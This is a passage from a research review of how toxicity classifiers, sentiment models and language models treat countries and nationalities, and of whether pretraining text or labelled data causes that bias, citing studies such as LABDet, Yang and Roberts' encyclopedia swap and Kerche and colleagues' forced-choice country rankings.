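| Italy | 1.72% | 2.03% |

The classifier flagged harmless comments about Afghanistan more than four times as often as those about France. The three countries with the most toxic training comments also have the most false alarms. This pattern is consistent with the classifier having learned to treat the names themselves as signs of toxicity.

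But within each group of three, the countries rank differently by toxic share than by false positive rate, so the classifier can't simply have copied each country's toxic share. Iran has the largest toxic share in its group but the lowest false positive rate, while Iraq has about half of Iran's toxic share and a higher false positive rate. Ireland has a larger toxic share than France but a lower false positive rate.

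Chance is one possible reason. The table gives percentages but not comment counts, so 12.90% could be 4 comments out of 31 or 40 out of 310. With 31 comments, the standard error would be about six percentage points, and the order of the first three countries would mean very little.

The harmless comments may also differ in subject. A harmless comment about Afghanistan is more likely to mention bombs and killing than one about Italy, and those words could lead the classifier to flag a comment whatever country it names. Replacing "Afghanistan" with "Italy" in the comments about Afghanistan would show how much of the gap depends on the name.

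BERT already had associations with countries before it was trained on any of these comments. Ahn and Oh had it complete "A person from ___ is an enemy" and compared each country's probability with its probability when the sentence gave no trait. The English model ranked America first, followed by Iraq and Syria, while a Korean model ranked Japan first by a wide margin. Ahn and Oh connect these results to the history and politics of the countries where each language is spoken. America's rank shows that such associations affect not only poor countries but also powerful ones, which appear in plenty of text about conflict too.

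### Words that Perspective misjudged

Choosing a few countries in advance can miss the words that cause the most trouble, so Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021) selected words from tweets in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*. They ran Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, Perspective, on 73 million tweets from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines. For each country, they found words that were unusually common in the tweets Perspective rated toxic and kept those that were also typical of the country, which left between 260 and 666 words per country.

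A word can appear on such a list because Perspective reacts to it or because it often occurs near abuse. To tell these apart, Ghosh and colleagues put each noun and name into 33 templates in place of the word "person". The templates ran from "Here is a person", which scores 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, to "Person sucks", which scores 0.89. They then grouped words that changed the scores in similar ways:

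- Strong insults raised every template to a high score.
- Milder insults, along with some local slurs, raised the scores less.
- Identity words such as "Muslim", "Hindu", "Pakistani" and "feminist" raised the scores of templates in the middle of the range most.
- Some words made hardly any difference. Many of these were harmless, but some were local slurs that Perspective didn't recognise.

Perspective gave "You are a Tamilian!" a toxicity score of 0.74 and "You are a Californian!" a score of 0.17. A sentence containing a Hindi obscenity scored 0.10, but the same sentence with the English equivalent scored 0.97. Perspective could therefore flag Indian users for mentioning their identity while missing abuse written in Hindi. Both errors are consistent with training data that included little ordinary conversation from India.

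Ghosh and colleagues recruited 25 people in each country to check the word groups. Raters in India found the identity words no more offensive than the words Perspective ignored, so the higher scores were mistakes by local standards. But Nigerian raters found the words in their country's identity group, which included "africans", "feminist" and "maggot", slightly more offensive than those in the group of milder insults. Someone from outside Nigeria could easily have counted all of these words as false alarms.

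The Indian identity group also contains "Italian" and "Australian", which weakens the idea that Perspective learned to associate these words with toxicity from news about war and poverty. A simpler explanation is that people often name a nationality or religion when they insult someone, so any such word raises the toxicity score. News coverage might still explain why some nationalities raise the score more than others, but the study doesn't rank them.

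Perspective's training data wasn't available, so Ghosh and colleagues looked for the cause of the bias by training a similar classifier on public comments. They then deleted every comment containing any of 120 suspect words and retrained the classifier. The bias remained, and the classifier became worse at finding toxic comments. They infer that much of the bias was already in the pretrained model.

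### Newer moderation models

Many companies now use large language models or commercial moderation services instead of these older classifiers. Perspective, which once handled 500 million requests a day, is closing, and *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) considers what others can learn from it.

Those services have some of the same faults. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw. They found that the services often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech, and flagged too much harmless content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others.

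The score a hateful sentence about a group receives also depends on which system a website uses. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, gave seven systems the same hateful sentences about 125 groups. For sentences about Christians, the average score ranged from 0.59 to 0.97 across the systems. Some of this variation reflects how each company sets its scale, but no single pattern of bias describes all seven systems.

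*Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) varied the speaker instead of the target by putting "The [ethnicity] person said" before a statement. This changed some of the language models' classifications, more often for some ethnicities than others. Larger models were more consistent.

The most careful recent test is by Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, who ran four current Chinese language models in September 2026. They used 421 templates that exist in identical form for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. For each group g they calculated

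excess error = average over templates of [error for g − mean error for the other six groups]

with e­rrors counted as 1 and correct answers as 0. They did this separately for the 325 hateful templates and the 96 harmless ones.

When the test statements were not matched across groups, the model GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On identical templates, the excess shrank to 3.6 percentage points. Much of the original gap came from reclaimed slurs, which the test set includes only for some groups. The gap between Afghanistan and France in Ahn and Oh's table might also shrink if the comments were identical.

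Some failures to catch hate speech still occurred on identical templates. The model Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 points more often than the same statements about other groups, and those about immigrants 2.9 points more often. It classified some attacks on immigrants as legitimate political opinion. When Wang and Song gave it a written definition of hate speech that mentions national origin but not immigration status, the gap for immigrants rose to 6.7 points. Its stated reason was that "immigrants are not listed among the protected groups in the provided definition". This error came from applying the definition literally and has little to do with how the media portray immigrants.

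None of these studies is designed to compare countries. Fasching and Lelkes' twelve categories of group do not include nationality, and Wang and Song's seven groups include immigrants in general but no particular nationality. *Obscured but Not Erased* (2025) replaces nationalities with personal names in tests of GPT-4, Gemini and Claude models, but those models were answering questions rather than moderating posts. Putting "Afghans", "Nigerians" and "Norwegians" into Wang and Song's harmless templates would be a simple way to test whether the old pattern persists.

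Language coverage is also still uneven. According to *TWGuard* (2026), most models that screen requests to AI systems learn mainly from English. Google's ShieldGemma is one example, and Meta's Llama Guard supports only eight languages. Swapping names in English sentences can't reveal any problems this causes.

### Arabic and Hebrew on Meta's platforms

Meta's moderation during the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021 shows how people from one place can have more posts removed even if no classifier has learned that the place is bad. After Meta's Oversight Board asked for an independent review of whether the company moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias, Meta commissioned the consultancy BSR (2022) to do it. BSR interviewed staff and affected users, examined individual cases and reviewed internal data.

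BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. Meta's systems also proactively detected potentially violating content at a much higher rate in Arabic. BSR attributes the higher detection rate largely to Meta's policy on dangerous organisations, which reflects American law on designated terrorist groups, and to Meta having a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew.

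Because Meta had no classifier for Hebrew, fewer Hebrew posts were wrongly flagged, but more harmful ones stayed online. Meta had also lost Hebrew-speaking staff and moderators just before the crisis, which made the problem worse. Some Israelis still had posts wrongly removed.

BSR thinks the Arabic classifier was probably less accurate for the Palestinian dialect, which is less common than others. The classifier was trained on human reviewers' decisions and probably reproduced their mistakes, since some of them may not have understood the dialect. Meta may also have sent posts to reviewers who spoke a different dialect. Hebrew reviewers rarely faced this problem, because Hebrew is more standardised and most of its speakers live in Israel.

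Another reason the policy on dangerous organisations affected Palestinians more is that Hamas governs Gaza, and Meta made no exception for praising a banned organisation's work as a government. Legal lists of terrorist groups also focus disproportionately on people and organisations that identify as Muslim. In one case, a worker at an outside contractor copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, and blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa. This hid posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites, from search results. The effect was much like that of a learned association between a place and terrorism, but a person working from a list of words caused it.

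BSR calls all this unintentional bias and found no evidence that Meta meant to harm either group. Meta paid for the review, which is some reason to be cautious about that conclusion but also makes the criticisms more credible. The published report gives no error rates, because the internal data wasn't good enough for formal disclosure. A higher number of wrongful removals per user also doesn't establish a higher false positive rate. If Arabic speakers posted more about the fighting, or Meta checked more of their posts, they would have more posts wrongly removed even if the system were equally accurate across languages. BSR notes that no one knew how common violations were in each language.

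The remedies it proposed include a working Hebrew classifier, possibly a separate classifier for each Arabic dialect, better routing of posts to reviewers, and checks on additions to blocklists. They have little to do with the content about Palestinians in a model's training data. In *An Independent Due Diligence Exercise into Meta's Human Rights Impact*, Sissons (2022) wrote that Meta would implement 10 of the 21 recommendations in full and four in part, assess whether another six were feasible, and take no further action on one.

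## Two experiments that trace a classifier's bias to its training text

When a classifier gives a sentence a worse score because it names Afghanistan, it may have learned this from the labelled comments it trained on or from the much larger pretraining data behind its embeddings. Swapping country names can detect the bias but can't show which data it came from. Two groups of researchers have tried to find the source. One kept nationalities out of the labelled examples, so that any association with them had to come from pretraining. The other kept the labelled examples fixed and changed the pretraining data.

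### Training on sentiment without nationalities

Köksal, Yalcin and colleagues (2023) introduced a method called LABDet in *Language-Agnostic Bias Detection in Language Models with Bias Probing*. They froze a pretrained language model so that later training could not alter its embeddings, then trained a small classifier on top of it to separate positive sentences from negative ones.

The researchers wrote their own training sentences rather than use existing collections of reviews, because a complaint about a Mexican restaurant could teach a classifier to treat "Mexican" as negative. They wrote about ten templates per language, such as "This experience is making me feel happy", and varied the nouns and adjectives. This gave them more than 3,500 training sentences in each of six languages, with no mention of any nationality.

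They then gave the classifier neutral sentences, such as "This Syrian person is average", and calculated

relative sentiment = s(sentence with the nationality) − s(same sentence with a blank)

where s is the classifier's score for positive sentiment, and the blank is the placeholder that such models use for a hidden word. Subtracting the score for the blank removes whatever the rest of the sentence contributes.

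When a nationality was added to the sentence "This person is neutral", a Turkish language model scored it +0.16 for Turkish and −0.17 for Greek. A Dutch model scored it −0.40 for Turkish and +0.40 for Greek. The two models rank the nationalities in opposite orders, although events in Turkey and Greece are the same in either language. People write different things in Turkish and in Dutch, and the models' developers also built them differently.

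These numbers come from a single sentence, but the method is fairly stable across many sentences. Two different kinds of classifier gave nationality scores that correlated at 0.94 on average. Replacing the hand-written neutral sentences with real ones from the web gave a correlation of 0.89, except in Arabic, where the results differed considerably. The scores are therefore unlikely to be mostly noise. These checks don't entirely rule out a quirk of the training sentences, because a classifier trained on sentences that never mention nationality hasn't learned to ignore it.

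### Comparing the scores with BERT's training text

To test whether the scores reflect a model's training text, Köksal and colleagues examined the English model BERT, which was trained on English Wikipedia and a collection of books. They extracted every sentence in that text that contained one of 30 nationalities or broader labels such as "African". They hid that word and had another classifier rate how positive the rest of the sentence was. The average rating for a nationality shows how positive the sentences that mention it are in BERT's training text.

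The correlation between this average and relative sentiment was 0.59, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.8 based on 30 cases. Nationalities that appear in more positive sentences therefore tend to get better scores, but the relationship accounts for only about a third of the variation.

The table shows eight of the 30. The last column is a new calculation of the score predicted by a straight line fitted to all 30.

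| Nationality | Sentences | Average positivity | Relative sentiment | Predicted by the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syrian | 43,000 | 0.55 | −0.20 | −0.27 |
| Turk | 7,000 | 0.57 | −0.48 | −0.22 |
| Afghan | 24,000 | 0.60 | +0.06 | −0.14 |
| German | 593,000 | 0.63 | −0.21 | −0.06 |
| Arab | 106,000 | 0.64 | −0.38 | −0.04 |
| Nigerian | 25,000 | 0.68 | +0.24 | +0.06 |
| Brazilian | 76,000 | 0.72 | +0.40 | +0.16 |
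| American | 1,554,000 | 0.72 | +0.08 | +0.16 |

"Syrian" fits the media explanation well, with the least positive sentences and a clearly negative score. "Brazilian" and "Turk" fall on the expected sides of zero but much further out than the line predicts. "Afghan", "Israeli" (+0.04) and "Vietnamese" (+0.03) fall on the wrong side, so three of the five nationalities with the least positive text score slightly better than a blank. Köksal and colleagues write that Syrian, Israeli and Afghan have consistently negative scores across their models, but their English figures don't show this for Israeli or Afghan.

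The row for "Turk" may reflect the word itself more than the nationality. The word appears in only 7,000 sentences, about a fortieth as many as "Greek", so the count probably leaves out "Turkish". "Turk" is a rather old-fashioned noun that an encyclopedia would use mostly in accounts of Ottoman history, and "This Turk person" is not normal English. Without that row, the correlation falls to about 0.54.

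"Arab" has a very negative score, although the training sentences that mention it are close to average. An average can hide particular associations. If most sentences about Arabs concern poetry, trade or geography and a few thousand concern terrorism, the average may look ordinary even though the model learns to associate Arabs with terrorism.

### Why the correlation does not establish a cause

Köksal and colleagues describe their result as "strongly suggesting a causal relationship" between pretraining data and bias. This is reasonable, since the frozen model must have learned its associations somewhere and BERT's training text is the obvious source. But they didn't change any of that text to see whether the scores changed. The correlation also doesn't show which feature of the text matters, because several vary together.

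Barriere and Cifuentes found that familiarity was weakly linked to more positive scores for names. Sentence counts can't be the whole explanation, because "Afghan" and "Nigerian" appear about equally often but have quite different scores.

Another possible explanation is who writes the text. The United States has about 21,000 active editors on English Wikipedia, Britain 6,000 and India 4,000. Köksal and colleagues suggest that people who write about their own country help to give it a better score. They can do this without flattering it. An editor in Kerala who writes about local schools, films and football clubs adds thousands of ordinary sentences to the ones about conflict. Consistent with this, Narayanan Venkit, Gautam and colleagues (2023) found in *Nationality Bias in Text Generation* that the language model GPT-2 wrote stories biased against countries with fewer internet users. But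 such countries are often poorer, so this correlation too has several possible causes.

The classifier that rated BERT's training sentences could also share BERT's bias, because it was built on RoBERTa, a closely related model trained partly on the same encyclopedia. Hiding the word "Syrian" leaves "Damascus" and "Aleppo" in the sentence. If the classifier lowers a sentence's rating because of those names, the training text will seem more negative than it is, and the two measurements will agree partly because they contain the same error.

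The study's historical explanations are plausible but too flexible to test the theory, because it is easy to find an event that accounts for a result after seeing it. Köksal and colleagues connect the low score for Turks in Dutch to the Turkish minority in the Netherlands, and the high score for Turks in German to the large Turkish minority in Germany. They attribute the low scores for Germans in other European languages to the world wars, and the high score for Koreans in Turkish to Turkey's part in the Korean War.

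### Swapping the encyclopedia

Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, changed the pretraining text to test whether Chinese censorship affects software that learns from Chinese text. They compared Chinese Wikipedia, which the Chinese government has blocked in full since 2015, with its domestic rival, Baidu Baike, which is about 16 times larger. Baidu reviews every edit before publication and requires editors to register their real names. On sensitive subjects, editors may cite only government outlets.

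Other researchers had already trained word embeddings on each encyclopedia with Word2Vec, an older method that gives every word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that occur near it. The method was the same in both cases. Yang and Roberts then built two versions of a headline classifier as follows:

1. They labelled about 5,000 Chinese news headlines as positive, negative or neutral, and used the positive and negative ones for training in their main analysis.
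2. They represented each headline by the average of its words' embeddings, once with those from Baidu Baike and once with those from Wikipedia.
3. They trained the same type of classifier on each version, with identical labels.
4. They ran both classifiers on headlines from Google News that contained words from ten political categories, such as "freedom" or "surveillance", and compared the predictions with human labels.

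They repeated this with three types of classifier: Naive Bayes, a support vector machine and a small neural network. They also repeated it with embeddings from 1947 to 2016 issues of the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper.

The table shows how much the predicted sentiment changes when another source replaces Wikipedia. A negative number means the predicted sentiment is lower for headlines in that category.

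| Category of headline | Baidu, Naive Bayes | Baidu, support vector machine | Baidu, neural network | *People's Daily*, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.13 | −0.06 | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| Democracy | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Elections | −0.11 | −0.06 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| Collective action | −0.13 | −0.07 | −0.05 | −0.06 |
| People the party denounces | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
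| Social control | +0.03 | 0.00 | +0.03 | +0.01 |
| Surveillance | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| The Communist Party | +0.03 | +0.01 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| Historical events | −0.04 | +0.01 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| People the party praises | +0.06 | +0.06 | +0.06 | +0.06 |

If the classifiers count a negative headline as 0 and a positive one as 1, −0.13 means a net 13 headlines in every 100 change from positive to negative. If they count a negative headline as −1, it means half as many. With Baidu's embeddings, all twelve results for freedom, democracy, elections and collective action are negative, and ten of them are statistically significant at the 5% level. Headlines about people the party praises score higher with every classifier, and the other categories hardly change.

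The choice of encyclopedia made almost no difference to accuracy. The neural network classified 82.8% of headlines correctly with Baidu's embeddings and 81.6% with Wikipedia's. A developer who compared only these figures would slightly prefer Baidu's and would not notice that headlines about democracy scored lower with them.

One of the affected headlines reports the Taiwanese president Tsai Ing-wen's hope that Hong Kong can enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. Human readers and the Wikipedia version labelled it positive, but the Baidu version labelled it negative. For a headline about cancel culture spreading through the West, the Baidu version matched the human readers' negative label, and the Wikipedia version labelled it positive. Both headlines contain a word for freedom. Wikipedia's embeddings may therefore associate freedom too strongly with positive sentiment, so they are a comparison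 and not a neutral standard.

### What the swap can and cannot locate

LABDet compares groups, such as Syrians and Brazilians, that differ in many ways besides the tone of the sentences about them. The embedding swap keeps the headlines, the labels and the type of classifier the same, so any difference in the predictions must come from the embeddings. This makes the swap stronger evidence than a correlation, even one much higher than 0.59.

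The experiment still doesn't identify what in the encyclopedias causes the difference. The encyclopedias differ in size, subjects, writers and censorship, and Yang and Roberts say they can't isolate the effect of censorship. Word2Vec training is also partly random, so two sets of embeddings trained on the same encyclopedia would not match exactly. Training several sets on each source would show how much they vary. This randomness probably can't explain the main result, because chance would not lower the scores for democratic ideas so consistently, both with the encyclopedias and with the *People's Daily*.

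Yang and Roberts expected training on Baidu to make dissidents and activists look worse, but the headline scores barely changed. They attribute this to censors having removed so much about these people that the embeddings contained no strong association of any kind. A country missing from the training data might similarly get a weak or erratic score rather than a low one.

Both studies are limited as evidence about geography. LABDet concerns nationalities, but more than 90% of the relevant sentences in BERT's training text came from Wikipedia and the rest from books. Yang and Roberts included a newspaper, the *People's Daily*, but their categories are political ideas and people, not places. That newspaper also follows a party line, whereas critics of foreign news usually complain that editors favour war and disaster. Neither study compares a model trained on such news with an otherwise identical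 one that wasn't.

### Changing the news a model learns from

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, came closer by using ordinary American journalism. They gave copies of RoBERTa extra pretraining on either left-leaning or right-leaning news, then trained each copy to detect hate speech. The labelled examples and training settings were the same for every copy. They had also filtered out hateful text, so any effect had to come from material that most people would consider acceptable.

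The left-leaning version was better at judging hate speech against Muslims (90.0 vs. 88.7 for the right-leaning version) and Black people (89.9 vs. 88.8). The right-leaning version was better at judging hate speech against Christians (89.6 vs. 87.8) and men (86.9 vs. 85.6). All ten gaps between the two versions are under two points. Overall scores varied by a few tenths of a point between runs, and scores for single groups presumably varied more, so some of the smaller gaps could be chance.

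The small effects may understate the influence of news in general. RoBERTa had already learned from a vast amount of text, and Feng and colleagues only added to it. Left-leaning and right-leaning American outlets may also both cover Iraq or Somalia mostly through stories about violence, and an experiment that compares the two can't detect a habit they share. The experiment also measured how well each version of the model judged hate speech, not whether it gave harmless sentences about a group worse scores.

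Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, used a design that distinguishes what news is about from how it is written. They gave Llama 2, an older open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese text, extra pretraining on one of three collections:

- Chinese newspaper articles that followed a script from the central government.
- Other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length.
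- General Chinese web pages.

They then trained every version on the same English instructions, asked each one about Chinese politics and had GPT-4o judge which answers were more favourable to the government. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original version to almost 80% of the questions asked in Chinese. The other two collections also made its answers more favourable, but by less. Since the first two collections covered similar topics, the extra effect of the scripted articles must come largely from their wording or emphasis. A similar experiment on countries would separate the effect of training on news about a war from the effect of how that news describes it.

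The effect could be smaller in a commercial model, because the experiment's model was trained on the articles just before its instruction training, and models tend to retain recent material best. Waight and colleagues got similar results with the newer Llama 3.1 but say they don't know how closely the experiment imitates commercial training. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports a matching pattern in an audit of a recent model, GPT-5.5, in 38 countries. The less free a country's media were, the more favourable the answers in its own language were to those in power, relative to answers in English. These results concern written answers about governments, so they don't show that a sentiment classifier would rate Chinese people or streets more highly.

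No experiment described here changes how often news links a particular country with war. A direct test could train two copies of a model on the same war reports and travel articles, but swap "Afghanistan" and "Portugal", along with their cities and common surnames, in the second copy's text. If "Portuguese" then scored lower in the second copy than in the first, the stories would be the cause. The model would need to be trained from scratch, or at least have had little earlier training on text about either country.

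### How much news is in the training data

The influence of news also depends on how much of it is in a model's training data. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched two large collections of web text used for pretraining for pages from state and public media, which range from the BBC to Russia's RT. In English, these outlets supplied well under 1% of pages in every year from 2013 to 2025. They supplied far more in some languages with less web text, including 17.8% in Uyghur, 7.8% in Belarusian, 7.0% in Hausa and 5.3% in Arabic. These figures exclude privately owned newspapers, which would raise all of them.

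Nearly all of those pages in Hausa, a language of Nigeria and Niger, came from editorially independent broadcasters. Many of these are probably the Hausa services of foreign broadcasters such as the BBC. If so, a model could learn much of what it associates with northern Nigeria from international news, even when its training text is in Hausa.

The mix of state-media pages in English has changed too. Government-controlled outlets produced 39% of them in 2013 and 93% in 2025, mostly because independent broadcasters have recently blocked the programs that collect web pages. Both figures use the 2025 classification of outlets, but the 2022 classification gives a similar rise, from 33% to 82%. Government-controlled outlets have little reason to dwell on their own country's poverty, so this trend could give some authoritarian countries a more positive image in newer models.

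Counting pages by website underestimates how widely news text spreads. Waight and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in one training collection shared long passages with state-coordinated articles, and only 12% of those documents came from known government or news sites. Removing every news site from the training data would therefore leave most of this text in place.

### When the labelled examples matter more

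Pretraining doesn't always decide the final score. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) measured how negative RoBERTa's completions were for sentences about groups of people, using 50 words such as "gay" and "Muslim". They then trained RoBERTa to detect toxic comments. The finished classifier tended to raise more false alarms for groups with more negative completions. The correlation was 0.59, by coincidence the same as LABDet's.

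Most of that correlation disappeared when Steed and colleagues accounted for the labelled comments. A one standard deviation increase in the negativity of the completions went with a 3.7% rise in the false positive rate, while a 10% increase in toxic comments among those mentioning the group went with a 6.3% rise. They also trained a version without pretraining. It was much less accurate, but its bias across the 50 words still correlated at 0.64 with the normal version's. Web text and labelled comments contain the same prejudices, so bias that correlates with one can come from the other.

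In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) found a much stronger effect of pretraining in programs that summarise text. They took short biographies from Wikipedia and replaced each person's name with one from another country, but left the stated nationality unchanged. When they renamed a French sprinter "Naoki Tsukahara", a summary said he was born in Tokyo. After training on British news summaries, the language model BART made such errors for 27.1% of Asian names, 13.1% of European names and 3.7% of African names.

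The errors were most common for nationalities that BART could already guess from a name before it learned to summarise. When Ladhak and colleagues trained it instead on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, or from the New York Times, the errors became much rarer but still affected the same nationalities. The study shows only that an association with a place can survive later training, because the errors are not insults and the study didn't vary the news in BART's pretraining.

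The two results are compatible if pretraining matters most where the labelled examples contain little information about the association. Thousands of labelled comments mention Muslims or gay people, and each one gives a toxicity classifier some evidence about those words. A model rarely learns from news summaries to separate a Japanese-sounding name from Japan. LABDet is an extreme case, since its training sentences contain no nationalities.

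Moral scorers for images are probably more like LABDet. Zhu and colleagues' scorer also leaves its pretrained model frozen, and few of the rated pictures can show any one country, so most of what the scorer associates with Lagos or Kabul must come from CLIP's pretraining.

An experiment much like the encyclopedia swap is possible with images. Researchers have released versions of CLIP that share a network design but were trained on different web collections. An analyst could fit the same regression to the same SMID ratings using each version's embeddings, then score identical photographs of stoves and front doors from many countries. If the gap between Nigeria's and Norway's average scores changed with the collection, the pretraining data would have caused the change. Schramowski and colleagues compared pretrained networks for Q16 only on accuracy, and the LAION result on gender is a correlation,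 like LABDet's.

Measuring how much of this bias comes from news would require training two new models on the same web collection, one with news captions and their copies removed and the other with an equal number of captions removed at random. Removing the same number from each would keep the amount of training data from affecting the comparison.

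## Language models asked to judge places and their people

General language models now do much of the scoring that developers once used small classifiers for. A developer describes the task in a sentence and asks for a number, and the same model can screen comments, rank job applications and advise travellers, so one negative association with a country could affect many tasks. In most tests for such associations, researchers ask models outright which places have better people. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) examines decision models, a related kind of model that returns a probability for every possible label instead of a written answer.

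### Rating residents from 0.0 to 9.9

In *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) gave five language models descriptions of 2,000 places around the world. Each prompt listed a place's coordinates, address and several nearby places, followed by a topic such as "Average Morality of Residents". The researchers told the models to rate the place on that topic from 0.0 to 9.9, relative to everywhere else people live, and to reply only with the rating.

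Manvi and colleagues started with topics that have correct answers. They measured accuracy by Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which is 1 when two lists put the places in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. For infant mortality, ρ was between 0.68 and 0.83, so the models could tell poorer areas from richer ones fairly well. The sensitive topics were residents' likability, attractiveness, morality, intelligence and work ethic. They count any geographic pattern in these ratings as bias, so they would consider a model unbiased if it gave every place the same rating, rated places at random or refused.

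The models largely agreed with one another on sensitive topics such as intelligence and morality. They gave low ratings to much of Africa and parts of the Middle East and South Asia, and high ratings to North America, Europe, Australia and parts of East Asia. They agreed much less on control topics such as average body temperature, which should hardly vary by place. Ratings on the sensitive topics also rose with infant survival, which Manvi and colleagues used as a stand-in for socioeconomic conditions. The highest correlation was 0.70, for GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings of intelligence. The highest for morality was 0.63, for Gemini Pro.

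A rank correlation ignores how far apart the ratings are, so Manvi and colleagues combined it with two other quantities in a bias score:

B = ρ × MAD × a²

Here ρ is the correlation with infant survival and a is the share of prompts that the model answered. MAD is the mean absolute deviation, the average distance between a rating and the model's mean rating. Squaring a rewards refusals, because a model that answers half the prompts gets a quarter of the score it would get by answering all of them.

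The table shows the results for morality. The third column uses the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. The study reports this average only for OpenAI's models.

| Model | ρ, most probable rating | ρ, probability-weighted rating | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.63 | – | 0.77 |
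| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.55 | – | 0.38 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.17 | – | 0.02 |

Dividing the bias score by ρ gives a minimum for the ratings' average distance from their mean, because a can't exceed 1. For Gemini Pro's morality ratings, that distance was at least 1.2 points, enough to affect a decision. For GPT-4 Turbo's, it was only about 0.1 points if the model answered every prompt. GPT-4 Turbo's probabilities still favoured richer places, but on some topics this kind of bias changed the weighted rating only in the fourth decimal place. Such small differences would matter mainly in a system that uses the exact probabilities, as decision models do.

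The prompts describe no events, so the gaps come from what the models associate with each place. Manvi and colleagues attribute the gaps to the models' training text but did not examine any of it. Asking for a rating relative to other places also encourages a model to rate places differently. All five models are now several generations old.

### Forcing a choice between two places

Chatbots often avoid judging places. When asked for the best country in the world, ChatGPT gave a long answer about different criteria. In *The silicon gaze* (2026), Kerche, Zook and Graham therefore asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to choose between two places and told it "You have to pick one". Between March and May 2025 they sent it 20.3 million queries, such as "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" The queries covered 311 comparisons and included countries as well as states, cities and neighbourhoods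 in the United States, Britain and Brazil.

They put each pair to the model in both orders, because it sometimes favoured whichever place came first. For 197 countries, that takes 197 × 196 = 38,612 queries per comparison. A country's score is then

score = pairs won in both orders − pairs lost in both orders

and can run from −196 to 196.

On "Where are people smarter?", every high-income country ranked in the top group. In Africa, every country except Tunisia and South Africa was in the middle or below, and Chad came last. Foreign war reporting can hardly explain a similar divide within Brazil, where São Paulo ranked high for smartness and the poorer northern states of Amazonas and Maranhão ranked low. Some other questions gave quite different results. Iran ranked first for poetry, Nigeria and Brazil scored highly for music, and Costa Rica had the best "vibes".

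The rankings probably exaggerate the model's preferences. Kerche and colleagues set its temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to 0.1. That raises the odds between two answers to the tenth power. If the model would normally choose Germany over Brazil 60% of the time, the odds rise from 1.5 to 1 to about 58 to 1, and at this setting it chooses Germany 98% of the time. A country can therefore come last because of many slight preferences against it. The choices were also sometimes inconsistent. The model could prefer A to B and B to C, but not A to C.

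About 16% of the country comparisons ended in a tie or a refusal. These were most common for questions about ugliness, stupidity or laziness and least common for questions about safety, corruption or political stability. Kerche and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback causes this pattern by discouraging insults to individuals more than judgements of whole societies. If so, the training affects which associations a test can detect.

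Kayser-Bril (2026), in *Never tell an AI you're from Naples*, used the same method on European cities for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making. He tested four downloadable models: Google's Gemma 3, one from the French company Mistral, the French research model Lucie and the Polish government's PLLuM. All four ranked Stockholm and Vienna at or near the top for intelligence and Sofia, Marseille and Naples near the bottom. Correlations between the models' results ranged from 0.47 to 0.77. PLLuM did not favour Warsaw, and neither French model favoured Paris or Marseille, so the developers' home countries seem to have made little difference.

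When Kayser-Bril asked for the most stupid cities, only Gemma 3's list correlated negatively with its own list of the most intelligent cities. All four models even ranked cities by "applestogliggogistest", a word he had invented. Lucie and PLLuM seemed to put Stockholm or Vienna first in almost any category, so their intelligence rankings probably reflect a general preference for certain city names. GPT-4o-mini's answers depended more on the question, since it ranked North Korea first for stinginess and last for vibes.

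Small changes in wording can also alter such choices. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models gave different moral verdicts when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" were changed to "(A)" and "(B)". Reversing the order of two countries guards against order effects but not against the effects of labels or other wording.

Not all forced choices favour rich countries. *Utility Engineering* (2025) had models choose between outcomes involving different numbers of people from different countries, then calculated how many lives in one country a model treated as equal to a given number in another. GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model in the same family, ranked rich countries as smarter, so a model in this family may rate a country's people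 low without giving their lives less weight.

Models also differ in how readily they choose one region over another. *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave ten models 100 neutral prompts that forced a choice between regions. GPT-3.5 had the highest bias score, 9.5, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the lowest, 2.5. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 kept naming particular regions even when the prompt stated that the options were equivalent. The study suggests that later training and careful data selection may explain the lower scores, but comparing finished models can't test this.

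### Estimating what people value

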